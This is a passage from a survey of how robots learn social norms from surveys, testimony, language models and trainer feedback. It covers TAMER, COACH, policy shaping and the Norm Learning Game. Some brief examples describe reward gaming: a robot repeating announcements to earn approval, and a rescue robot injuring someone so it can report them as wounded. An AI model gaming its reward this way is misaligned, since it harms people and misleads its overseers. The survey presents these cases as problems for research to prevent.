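| No | 0.9 × 0.19 + 0 = 0.171 | 0.9 × 1 + 0 = 0.9 |

The published algorithm is more general, since its formulas also allow for answers that are uncertain or missing.

In the simplified version, the gap between the bounds shrinks by a tenth with every answer, whatever the answer is, and is about 0.04 after 30 answers. The interval's width therefore reflects the amount of evidence, and its position reflects how far people agree. Recent answers also count for more. The latest has a weight of 0.1, and one from ten answers earlier has a weight of about 0.035. This helps the robot keep up when norms change, but it is a drawback when the order only reflects who replied first, and it gives extra weight to a late burst of hostile answers. A designer could remove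 the effect by giving the nth answer a weight of 1/(n + 1). Two yeses and a no would then produce [0.5, 0.75] in any order.

### Mistaking the room

In *Mental Representations*, Sarathy and colleagues ran the algorithm on 30 people's yes-or-no answers about what is permitted in a library and on a jogging path. As it processed each person's answers, its intervals narrowed towards the actual shares of yes answers. It also distinguished between the two places for actions such as running, which people accept on the path but not in the library. However, the researchers told it which scene each answer concerned, whereas a robot moving through a building has to identify the scene itself.

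To see what happens when a robot can't reliably identify its setting, Sarathy and colleagues simulated two learners that received respondents' judgements as they moved from a library into a boardroom. One learner always identified the room correctly. The other could not identify the room with certainty near the threshold, so it counted what it observed there partly towards the library and partly towards the boardroom.

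| Is it permitted? | Respondents who said yes | Learner that knew its room | Learner that was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

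The learner's final intervals contained the true share for all ten norms with data when its room was known, but for only four when the room was uncertain.

The norm for talking shows how the errors arose. Only 42% of respondents said that talking is permitted in the library, but all of them accepted it in the boardroom. The unsure learner counted some of the boardroom evidence toward the library norm, which raised the norm's interval to [0.57, 0.78], above the true share. A robot that relied on this interval would conclude that most people accept talking in the library, when most do not. By contrast, most respondents rejected walking around in a boardroom, so the learner underestimated how acceptable it is in a library.

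The intervals did not reveal any of this. The unsure learner used its observations from the threshold twice, once for each room, so it had more data for each norm. Most of its intervals were about 0.22 wide, compared with 0.37 for the learner that made no mistakes. Its interval for drinking in the library even narrowed from [0, 1], although it had no library data for that norm. An uncertainty interval measures how much evidence the robot has assigned to a norm, so it cannot show that the robot assigned some of that evidence to the wrong norm.

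These were single runs, and the researchers decided where the learner would be unsure, so the test does not show how often a real robot would make such errors. The nurse assistant could make them at any doorway. For example, if it stood at Ms. Jones' open door and heard nurses chatting in the corridor, it might learn that chatting is acceptable at her bedside. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a robot could compare its intervals with survey results and, where they differ, correct either the norm or its way of recognising rooms. It could also ignore what it observes while standing in a doorway.

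### Learning from what people say

Outside surveys, people usually express norms in sentences. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that turns a sentence such as "You should not eat on the bus" into a behaviour, a context and a status (obligatory, optional or forbidden). The system stores how common a behaviour is separately, so it can learn both that stealing is forbidden and that people sometimes steal. It treats "should" and "must" alike as signs of obligation, so it loses the differences in deontic force that Malle measured.

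Each sentence assigns a mass of 0.9 to the status it expresses and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. To combine sentences, the system uses Dempster's rule. The rule multiplies the masses of two pieces of evidence, assigns each product to whatever the two claims have in common, and discards the products of contradictory claims:

combined mass of c = (sum of m₁(a) × m₂(b) over all a and b whose overlap is c) / (1 − K)

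K is the total of the discarded products, and dividing by 1 − K makes the remaining masses add up to 1 again.

Olson and Forbus describe a learner that receives five pieces of advice about eating on a bus. The driver and a sign allow it, two friends forbid it, and a stranger recommends it. The learner ends up with an interval of about [0.47, 0.48] for both "optional" and "forbidden". These intervals reflect the conflict, but they seem too narrow for five contradictory remarks. Under the simplified weighted update, they would still be 0.59 wide. In a test on 100 sentences about norms, the system answered all 94 questions about them correctly. This shows that it keeps track of what people tell it, but the test did not examine whether those people were sincere.

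Sincerity is central to Olson and Forbus's 2024 formal theory of normative testimony, which Olson develops further in *A Formal Theory of Norms*. Normative testimony is any statement about what one should or may do. The theory treats it as evidence of what the speaker believes, with a reliability weight that depends on the situation.

Suppose a nurse tells the robot in private that it doesn't have to knock on Ms. Jones' door, and the robot gives this a reliability weight of 0.9. Then a trainee whose supervisor is watching insists that the robot must knock, which gets a weight of only 0.3. The nurse's remark is ambiguous, because something one doesn't have to do may be either optional or forbidden. The robot can assign the 0.9 to "optional or forbidden" without dividing it between the two. The conflict K is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and Dempster's rule gives:

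- "need not knock": 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.73 = 0.863
- "must knock": 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.73 = 0.041
- uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.73 = 0.096

The interval for "need not knock" is therefore [0.863, 0.959]. The robot accepts a norm if the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9. The midpoint here is 0.911, so the robot accepts this norm.

The theory also sets requirements for combining testimony. The order of the statements must not affect the result, and processing the same statement twice must not count as new evidence. No speaker may completely override another, so the robot keeps some doubt about every statement. As long as the threshold for accepting a norm is above 0.5, the robot cannot accept two contradictory norms.

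These requirements have drawbacks. If order does not matter, old testimony counts as much as new, so the robot is slow to detect that a norm has changed. The threshold also has to suit the way the algorithm calculates the intervals. Every respondent in the library test accepted reading there, but Sarathy's algorithm gave an interval of [0.63, 1.0], with a midpoint of 0.815, so a robot with a threshold of 0.9 would not accept even that norm.

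The reliability weights are harder to justify. In the theory, listeners judge a speaker's honesty by how often they themselves would be honest in the same situation. A person can imagine being a trainee watched by a supervisor, but a robot has no such experience to draw on, and Olson and Forbus left this problem open. The theory also doesn't cover how the robot should treat a belief that is widespread but wrong. Olson handles that separately, with moral axioms that limit which norms a robot adopts.

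### Delphi, a model of the crowd

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues took the other approach in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents Delphi, a language model that predicts people's moral judgements. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets. The respondents were mostly educated, white crowd workers in the United States. The team used templates to produce some of the judgements from existing ones, by adding context to actions, turning statements into questions and reversing judgements. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also yielded the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the correct reply "no, it is kind".

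The team built Delphi by taking a model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions and training it to predict the crowd's judgement from a description. For an everyday situation, Delphi returns a label (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Its answers depend on context. Mowing the lawn late at night is "rude" when the neighbours are in town, but "okay" for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere.

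On 1,000 examples held out of training, crowd workers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included sample judgements, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without samples. The comparison favoured Delphi because the test examples came from the same datasets as its training data. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026. Delphi scored 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the training examples, which suggests that much of what it needed was already in the underlying model.

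People sent more than four million queries to an online version of Delphi and soon found its weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and the website added a disclaimer within days. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi also had trouble judging illegal acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

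Jiang and colleagues themselves examined two further weaknesses, cultural differences and social bias. Delphi rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. To test for social bias, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of these sentences, most often those about poor or homeless people, but only 0.2% when the sentences said that people *should have* the right. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect how the world is rather than how respondents think it ought to be, but a robot deciding how to treat a homeless patient could easily act on a description of the world as if it were a norm.

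The team selected 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about gender, race and other social identities, and asked crowd workers to correct Delphi's answers. Retraining Delphi with these corrections reduced the disagreement over rights from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The other remedy brings back explicit rules. For a query such as "mass genocide for greater good", the hybrid system gathers Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, its parts and paraphrases, along with verdicts from ten moral principles such as "do not kill". It marks which verdicts contradict each other, looks for the largest consistent set, with some verdicts counting for more than others, and takes a majority vote within that set. The hybrid rated this query as negative, whereas Delphi alone rated it as neutral. Accuracy improved by 3.7% on difficult queries from the website but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues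 do not consider the system ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions.

Delphi rates actions but does not choose them, so a robot that used it would have to describe in words each action it was considering and discard those that Delphi rated as bad. Other researchers have used Delphi in roughly this way to steer software agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game.

### Alfie, a robot that asks whether people agree

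*Alfie* (Turan, Schramowski and colleagues, 2020) connects a predictor of this kind to a talking robot head, also called Alfie. People ask it questions of the form "Should I ...?" or "Is it okay to ...?", and a program on a separate server calculates a moral score between −1 and 1. Alfie answers yes at 0.1 or above, no at −0.1 or below, and neutrally in between. The score depends on the similarity a language model calculates between sentences, so it reflects the model's training text rather than a survey.

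That made the score hard to correct, so the team had Alfie occasionally ask people whether they agreed with its answer and save their replies in a database. In a training mode, it also asked users moral questions from a list. Turan and colleagues planned to use the disagreements to adjust the scores, but reported no test of this. It is therefore unclear how many objections it would take to change an answer, which other answers would change with it, or whose objections should count. Turan and colleagues mention the Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages after many conversations with Twitter users, and a robot that learns from whoever talks to it runs a similar risk.

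### Choosing between the two routes

The best argument for a trained predictor is that it covers more situations. Sarathy's algorithm handles only the actions on its list, which must stay fairly short because the algorithm in its basic form considers every combination of yes and no. There are 16,384 combinations for 14 actions and more than a billion for 30. Delphi accepts any description, including of situations that no respondent ever judged. But it also returns a verdict when it has little basis for one, as with eating customs in India, whereas an explicit norm without evidence stays at [0, 1]. Alfie's neutral answer does not solve this problem, because a score near 0 can mean either that people disagree or that the model has no evidence.

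Explicit norms make a robot's decisions easier to explain, because the robot can cite the norm it followed and its designers can look up which answers support it. Delphi's "it's rude" merely restates the verdict. The hybrid version is better, because people can see which principle or paraphrase produced each part of the result.

They are also easier to correct. A supervisor who discovers that the robot has the wrong norm for Ms. Jones' door can change that entry without changing the others. The weighted update would be too small for this, since at p₂ = 0.1 a single correction moves the interval only a tenth of the way, so the designers would have to give the supervisor's correction a much larger weight. Correcting Delphi meant collecting about 200,000 new question–answer pairs and retraining the model, and errors remained.

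Predictors handle rewording poorly because their only input is words. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) found that Delphi's judgements depended on the question's phrasing. Two statements expressing the same underlying moral concern received overall scores of 3.5 and 10 out of 10. The paper argues that such lapses are less excusable in a program than in a person, because a program applies its judgements as a policy.

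Newer models give more consistent verdicts, though how consistent depends on the test. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases, but ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the rewording was mild. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) edited 2,939 scenarios in 11 ways, including changes to surface wording and point of view, and found that four models flipped 12.4% of their verdicts. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped most often, at 30.2%.

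A model can also become more consistent without judging better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral argumentation. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when the model was told about a conflict from each side in turn, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, barely down from 45.3% before training. If a nurse and a visitor quarrelled, a robot with such a model might side with whichever of them described the quarrel to it.

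A stored norm stays the same when someone rephrases a question, but the robot still has to work out which norm applies. For example, it must decide whether whispering to a visitor counts as talking and whether the alcove by the lift is part of the library. Getting this wrong can do as much damage as an unstable verdict, as in the case of the learner on the boardroom threshold.

A robot could also combine the routes when its interval for an action is close to [0, 1]. It could treat a model's prediction as one more source, with a low reliability weight, and ask people on the ward to confirm it. Until then, the prediction would provide some initial guidance, and the interval would stay wide enough to show that the robot had not yet asked anyone there.

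## Teaching a robot by instruction, reward and correction

Unlike survey respondents, who answer before the robot acts, a trainer can react to what the robot has just done. Suppose a nurse is teaching the robot nurse assistant how to enter Ms. Jones' room. She can press a button for "good" or "bad", tell the robot what to do, or point out which norm it has wrong. Designers have to decide what each signal means before a learning algorithm can use it.

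A robot could treat approval as reward and try to maximise the total. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) warn in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this often leads to "positive reward cycles", in which the learner repeats whatever earns approval. If a nurse approved whenever a robot delivering medicine announced itself, the robot could earn more by backing out and announcing itself again than by delivering the medicine. TAMER, COACH and policy shaping avoid this by treating feedback as a comment on the robot's behaviour.

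### TAMER: predicting approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The trainer watches the learner and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. In simplified form, feedback h changes the prediction as follows:

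new Ĥ(s, a) = old Ĥ(s, a) + step size × (h − old Ĥ(s, a))

Suppose the step size is 0.5 and every prediction starts at 0. The robot enters silently, the nurse presses −1, and the prediction for silent entry falls to −0.5. Every other action now has a higher prediction, so next time the robot tries one of them, perhaps knocking. If the nurse presses +1, the prediction for knocking rises to 0.5 and the robot keeps knocking. It will try announcing itself only if the nurse becomes dissatisfied with knocking. In the full program, the predictions depend on features of the situation, so what the robot learns at one door also applies to similar doors.

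TAMER chooses each action using only the approval it predicts for that action. Most reinforcement learning methods must also estimate later rewards, because an action's benefits may come much later. Knox and Stone argue that a human trainer has already taken these later effects into account when giving feedback. For example, a nurse who disapproves of silent entry has considered that it may startle Ms. Jones. If the nurse gives no feedback, TAMER's predictions stay the same, since she may have looked away or left.

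People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so when actions follow each other quickly, TAMER divides the feedback among recent actions according to how likely the trainer is to have meant each one. In one test, trainers taught a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb a hill. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, so each key press applied to roughly three actions.

Nineteen people trained the car and nine trained a Tetris player, and at least a quarter of each group could not program. By the third game, the trained Tetris players cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The best of four earlier methods reached 5 at that stage, though one of those methods cleared more than 580,000 lines after 3,000 games. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the player further. Human feedback therefore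 helped most at the start, which is when a robot on a ward would make most of its mistakes. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method to high-dimensional inputs.

### COACH: feedback relative to current behaviour

TAMER assumes that an action gets the same feedback regardless of how the learner behaved before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

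A nurse teaching a robot a norm might judge its behaviour against what it usually does. She might praise it for knocking if it used to barge in, but scold it for only knocking if it usually also announces itself. A robot that stored each reaction as evidence about knocking would treat her reactions as contradictory, although her norm had not changed.

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", instead interprets feedback as an estimate of an action's *advantage*:

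A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total to expect if it follows that policy from state s onwards. An action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose Q is 0 for entering silently, 5 for knocking and 10 for announcing itself. If the robot nearly always enters silently, V is about 0 and knocking has an advantage of about +5. If it nearly always announces itself, V is about 10 and the advantage of knocking is about −5. As the robot adopts the best action, its advantage falls towards 0, so the trainer can gradually stop praising that action.

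COACH uses the feedback f to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, α is the learning rate, and π(s, a) is the probability that the robot takes action a in state s. The gradient ∇π shows how to change θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the other way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the robot trying high-probability actions more often. If the feedback matches the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. In practice, the trainer has to estimate the policy by watching the robot.

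MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. If a trainer rewards an action with five rapid presses, which add up to +5, and later with a single press, the +1 makes TAMER lower its prediction of 5, possibly below the prediction for a worse action. Under COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. However, the only trainer knew how the algorithm worked, so the test doesn't show how well a nurse could use it.

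### Policy shaping: feedback as uncertain evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each piece of feedback as a "right" or "wrong" label that may be mistaken. If a trainer's labels are correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is right is:

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which updates a probability from evidence. If the action is right, each approval has probability C and each disapproval 1 − C. If it is wrong, these probabilities are reversed. When both possibilities are equally likely at first, each approval cancels a disapproval, so only the difference Δ between their counts matters. With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94.

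| Approvals minus disapprovals (Δ) | Probability if C = 0.8 | Probability if C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.73 |

If a trainer is right only 55% of the time, the robot needs about 14 more approvals than disapprovals to be as confident as it would be after two approvals from a trainer who is right 80% of the time. The robot therefore needs a good estimate of C, how often the trainer is right. It also loses information by keeping only the difference between approvals and disapprovals, since 52 approvals and 50 disapprovals give the same result as two approvals and no disapprovals. A trainer who is right 80% of the time would almost never produce such an even split, so it is more likely that the estimate of C is wrong or that the right action depends on something the robot overlooks, such as whether Ms.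 Jones is asleep.

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, multiplies the probability from feedback for each action by the probability the robot has learned from other rewards, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose a robot rewarded for speed has learned a probability of 0.7 for entering silently and 0.3 for announcing itself, while the probabilities from feedback are 0.06 and 0.94. The combined probability of announcing itself is about 0.87.

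The researchers tested Advise with a simulated trainer in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method's improvement over learning without feedback as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the best rival method. When the trainer gave feedback half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise still led in Frogger, by 0.22 to 0.09, but one rival beat it in Pac-Man, by 0.25 to 0.13.

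### A separate signal for unacceptable actions

Multiplying the probabilities is reasonable when the trainer's feedback and the robot's other rewards concern the same goal, but risky for norms. If the robot calculated a 99% probability that silent entry is best for speed, the combined probability of announcing would fall to about 0.14, even though the nurse's feedback had not changed.

In *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019) give the trainer separate buttons for how effective an action is and whether it is permissible. Their system, STAR, extends TAMER. It picks the action with the highest predicted effectiveness and checks whether the trainer would consider it permissible. If not, it tries the next best action.

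In the researchers' test, two programs took turns placing coloured Tetris blocks. Each had preferences about which colours should be next to each other. A move was unacceptable under one social code if it made the team as a whole worse off, and under a stricter code if it harmed any teammate. A program supplied the feedback in place of a human trainer. When the researchers merged the two signals, the players in most cases made about as many unacceptable moves as players that received no social feedback. With separate signals, the players learned within ten games to clear nearly as many rows as the social code allowed.

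The same problem could arise on a ward if a nurse used one "bad" button for both slow deliveries and silent entries. But STAR's solution only distinguishes permissible from unacceptable actions, so it cannot represent the difference between "frowned upon" and "forbidden". It also assumes that at least one permissible action is always available.

### Combining instructions with scores

The robot can learn from disapproval that it was wrong to enter silently, but not what it should have done instead. An instruction provides that information. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (Rosen and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning from both. The same group describes the method in more detail in a shorter paper, *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022).

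In the shorter paper, a simulated robot moves through a grid of 5 by 10 coloured cells. It has to reach a cell of the goal colour and avoid cells whose colours mark prohibited rooms, but it doesn't know at first what the colours mean. It learns a reward for each of five colours:

1. The robot calculates a policy from its current rewards and takes an action.
2. The trainer either names the action the robot should have taken or scores the one it took.
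3. After an instruction, the robot adjusts the colour rewards to make all the actions named so far more likely. It does this by maximising the product of their probabilities, ∏ π(named action | state).
4. After a score f, it adjusts the rewards to reduce −f × log π(action taken | state). A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely.

Because both signals change the rewards for colours, a lesson about one cell applies to every other cell of that colour.

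Hsiung and colleagues used several simulated trainers. One scored actions by their long-term effects under the robot's current policy. With this trainer, robots that valued future rewards reached the goal but often broke norms, while short-sighted robots rarely broke norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Another trainer compared each action with the best available path and penalised violations at once, whatever the robot's policy. Robots that valued future rewards then reached the goal with few violations. When the researchers combined this kind of scoring with instructions, more instructions tended to reduce violations and more scores tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70% instructions and 30% scores was the best compromise, though the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

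Rosen and colleagues found that people also mix the two methods when they teach a simulated robot. But the 70/30 result comes from programs that mixed them at random and whose scores did not depend on the robot's current policy. The workers who trained the virtual dog took past behaviour into account, and the simulated trainer that also considered past behaviour was the less successful one. Human trainers may therefore need a different mix or a different algorithm.

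An instruction can also leave its reason unclear. If the trainer tells the robot to turn left, the room on the right may be prohibited, or the left-hand path may simply be shorter. Different reward functions can explain the same instruction but may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Rosen and colleagues improved learning by letting trainers say which rooms were acceptable instead of directing each move. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) show that instructions work better when the learner has little autonomy, and descriptions, which give information about the reward function, work better when it has more. A robot that works alone for hours should therefore gain more from hearing that a room is off limits than from being told to turn left.

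### Learning who owns what

Some norms depend on facts that a robot cannot see, such as who owns a mug. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019), a person stops a cleaning robot from taking a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!" With this remark, the person tells the robot that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not take the mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

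Tan and colleagues' system stores these pieces of information separately. One example of a norm is "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means the robot must not throw away anything that has an owner. The system represents ownership as a probability. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the norm applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75, and the robot won't throw the wallet away if that value exceeds a threshold the user sets.

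The system learns norms from examples. When a trainer forbids an action on an object, the system looks for a rule that covers that object but few of those on which the trainer has allowed the action. When a trainer allows something that a rule forbids, the system narrows the rule. Suppose a nurse stops the robot from discarding her red cup and her blue cup, but lets it discard a red cup that nobody owns. A rule about ownership fits all three examples, unlike a rule about colour.

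Trainers can also state a norm directly, and the system adds exceptions if earlier examples require them. For instance, "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it". The system does not extend the rule to other people's belongings, because people rarely state a rule more narrowly than they mean it.

Once it has a norm, the robot can use a trainer's objection to infer who owns something:

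P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot has one rule against discarding owned objects and another against discarding red objects. It estimates a 50% chance that a cup has an owner and a 40% chance that the cup is red. The probability that discarding it is forbidden is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If the trainer objects, the probability of ownership rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Without the rule about red objects, it would rise to 1. The system looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the trainer's permissions and prohibitions contradict the current rules.

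Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and three rules. With a judgement about every block and complete ownership information, the rules it learned correctly predicted 99.5% of what was allowed or forbidden. With judgements about a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, the figure was 76.1%, compared with 58.3% for assuming that everything is allowed. With so little information, the learned rules often differed considerably from the real ones, even when they gave the right answer.

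In another test, the system received a correction after every mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes when collecting the 20 blocks and about the same number when throwing them away. A robot that assumed everything was allowed made 8.75 and 15 mistakes, respectively.

The researchers also demonstrated the system on a Baxter robot. When a user said "No Baxter, that's mine!", the robot kept the object and left the user's other red objects alone. It later refused a second user's request to throw away one of the first user's objects. But when the second user claimed to be the only owner, the robot obeyed, so a user could get around the norm by lying. The system handles only prohibitions on the robot's own actions and cannot represent borrowing.

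### The Norm Learning Game

In the Norm Learning Game, which Malle and colleagues proposed in 2020, trainers correct a robot's norms directly. The robot begins with a norm base that assigns a deontic force to actions in particular contexts. For example, announcing oneself when delivering medicine to a patient's room might have a force of +0.8. If an action has no entry for a context, the robot treats it as irrelevant there.

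The trainer sets the scene in words and assigns the task of taking Ms. Jones her medicine. The robot proposes a plan, such as picking up the painkiller, going to her room, entering through the open door and handing it over. The trainer can then correct three kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Correction | Change to the norm base |
|---|---|---|
| The robot overlooks the doctor at the bedside. | The trainer names the context and the features that identify it. | A new variant of the context, with its own norms |
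| The robot doesn't know the norm for painkillers. | The trainer says it must first ask the chief physician. | A new norm for picking up painkillers |
| The robot puts entering before announcing itself. | The trainer says that announcing matters more. | A different force for one or both norms |

In the first version, the trainer chooses the type of correction and selects actions from a fixed list. Later versions would let people speak freely, and the robot would have to work out what kind of correction they meant. If a nurse said "not now" as the robot entered during an examination, she would probably be correcting the context. If the robot instead weakened the norm to deliver medicine, it might start to neglect deliveries elsewhere.

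The trainer's comparison in the last row ranks the norms but doesn't give the robot the numbers it needs to weigh them against other goals. Malle and colleagues propose treating efficiency as another norm, with a force of 0.3, for example. If announcing has a force of 0.8, the robot receives a penalty of 0.8 for entering silently and at most 0.3 for taking the time to announce itself. If the trainer's comparison had led the robot to give announcing a force of only 0.2, it might stay silent to save time. The robot receives penalties for violations but no rewards for compliance, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for all the things it isn't doing wrong.

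### Mistakes during training

Evaluative feedback usually comes after the robot has acted, so a robot that learns from disapproval may have to disturb patients before it learns not to. Knox and Stone similarly argue that cars should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers. Malle and colleagues address this by holding the Norm Learning Game in text and then in virtual reality, and letting a physical robot work among people only once it has proved reliable. The trainer can reject a bad plan before the robot carries it out. Mistakes are useful in this setting because they prompt trainers to state prohibitions they would not otherwise think of.

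*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) discusses the limits of simulation. Simulation lets robots practise quickly and without wear, but simulating a person requires a model of human behaviour and social norms, which is much of what the robot is supposed to learn. The Norm Learning Game partly avoids this problem by using human trainers. However, a trainer reading a plan cannot hear how loudly the robot will announce itself or see whether it startles a real patient. Training in virtual settings should therefore reduce mistakes on the ward, but some will remain.

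Even a few mistakes are too many when an action could cause real harm. Alkoby and colleagues exclude such actions from their method and say they need to be forbidden entirely. The starting norm base is an obvious place for these prohibitions, but its designers have to think of them first. Scheutz, in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, points out that instructors omit what seems obvious to them. Someone who asks a robot to build a fence may not mention that it must not take the wood from a neighbour's fence. Scheutz also imagines a rescue robot, ordered to find wounded people, that injures an unhurt person so that it can report them as wounded. He admits the example is almost comical, but argues that such cases are hard to prevent without explicit constraints.

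### Why explicit norms help

Explicit norms also address the objection that a robot trained by reward cannot state the norm behind its behaviour. A nurse assistant trained with TAMER, for instance, could explain why it announces itself only by saying that it predicts approval. With an explicit norm, it can cite a rule, and it can follow that rule even if it has never been rewarded for doing so.

Explicit norms may also speed up learning. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes a system that learns from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states. It must take the obligatory actions, which leaves fewer possibilities for reinforcement learning to explore.

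A robot can give reasons for its actions without explicit norms. GRACE, which Doğan and colleagues built to adjust a language model's scores, can also generate an explanation for an action that a person specifies. However, a plausible explanation may not describe what caused the robot to act, and correcting the explanation would not necessarily change its behaviour. Explicit norms also have a drawback, because designers have to provide the concepts used to express them. Reward learning can still handle details that are hard to put into words, such as how fast to approach a bed, as long as explicit norms limit which actions the robot considers.

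### Spoken correction with language models

Language models could make it easier to turn a trainer's remarks into explicit norms. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do parts of this, but none of those described here learns social norms from spoken correction.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) comes close to the required mechanism. After a user gives feedback to an ARMAR-7 robot, a language model revises a written list of rules. The model is prompted to add, change or remove rules, merge similar ones and avoid inventing details. However, the rules concern what the robot should remember, such as the time it saw the medicine. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model instead questions the user, then writes a numbered list of preferences for a home robot.

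Other systems change what a robot does. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot arm that remembers a user's preferences from one conversation to the next. When users changed their sandwich preferences, the arm followed the new ones in 20 of 24 subtasks. *LISN* (2025) uses language instructions to make a mobile robot approach or avoid particular people and areas.

Language models can also follow written household rules that have been reversed. In their LUDIUS tests, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes and retested models that had succeeded under the original rules. The models succeeded again in 56 of 57 cases. This suggests that a model that can already do a task will usually follow a correction once the robot has recorded it as a clear rule.

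Deciding how widely a correction applies is harder. A sandwich preference belongs to one person, so the robot can store it under that person's name. If a nurse says "don't talk to me while I'm counting pills", she may be stating her own preference or a norm for everyone on the ward. A robot that interprets her too narrowly will interrupt the next nurse, and one that interprets her too broadly may stay silent when it should warn someone of a mistake. The robot could ask which she meant, but frequent questions would be a nuisance.

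*The Robot's Inner Critic* (2026) argues that dependence on human feedback limits a robot's autonomy, and proposes replacing the human critic with a vision-language model that watches the robot's social behaviour and suggests improvements. The model could save nurses time by correcting behaviour that would be awkward anywhere, but people would still have to teach the robot the ward's own conventions.

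Existing benchmarks could help test spoken correction. In NormGym, Li and colleagues have models record their best guess at the hidden norm and their confidence in it, which would give a trainer something specific to correct. *NormAct* (2026) covers eleven types of task with unstated norms, such as waiting in a queue and respecting belongings. Researchers could correct a robot in one of these scenes and check whether it behaves better in another where the same norm applies.

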